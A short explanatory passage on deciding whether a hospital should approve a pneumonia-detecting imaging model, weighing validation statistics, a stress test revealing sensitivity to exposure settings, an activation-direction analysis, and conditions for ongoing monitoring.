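Most of the evidence about how well the model performs on the current machines comes from the validation study, and the clean maps add almost nothing to it. The model found 90 per cent of the 200 cases in the study, so its true detection rate probably lies between 85 and 93 per cent.

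For the new machines, the stress test matters most. In that test, 15 per cent of correct "healthy" answers became false alarms. Among the 720 healthy patients whom the model cleared in the validation study, that would mean 108 more false alarms, for a total of 188, which is over the hospital's limit. The maps did not reveal the problem because exposure affects the brightness of the whole lung, which is the area a good model should use. A hospital that relied on the validation study and the maps would have approved the model for both sets of machines.

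The team found a direction in the network's activations that carries the exposure setting. Disabling it reversed most of the errors, while disabling random directions of the same size reversed at most one, so the errors depend on that direction specifically. About 22 extra false alarms would remain, which is within the limit. But the model also missed ten more cases of pneumonia, so the network evidently uses the same direction for something relevant to the disease. It detected 170 of 200 cases, which means the true detection rate could be as low as 79 per cent. The supplier would do better to retrain the model on images with varied exposure, and the hospital would then have to validate the new version.

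The hospital can reasonably approve the model for its present machines and withhold approval for the new ones. Even the first approval leaves risks that the evidence does not cover. Only ten of the 200 pneumonia patients had a pacemaker. The model detected pneumonia in nine of them, but a sample this small is compatible with a true detection rate from about 60 to 98 per cent. The model may also use another shortcut that works at this hospital, and it would pass every test in the table until the conditions that shortcut depends on changed. No one observed doctors using the model, and an accurate model does not guarantee better diagnoses. The hospital should therefore attach conditions to its approval. It can compare a sample of the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses every month, collect more images from patients with pacemakers, and suspend the approval whenever the supplier changes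 the model or the hospital changes a machine.
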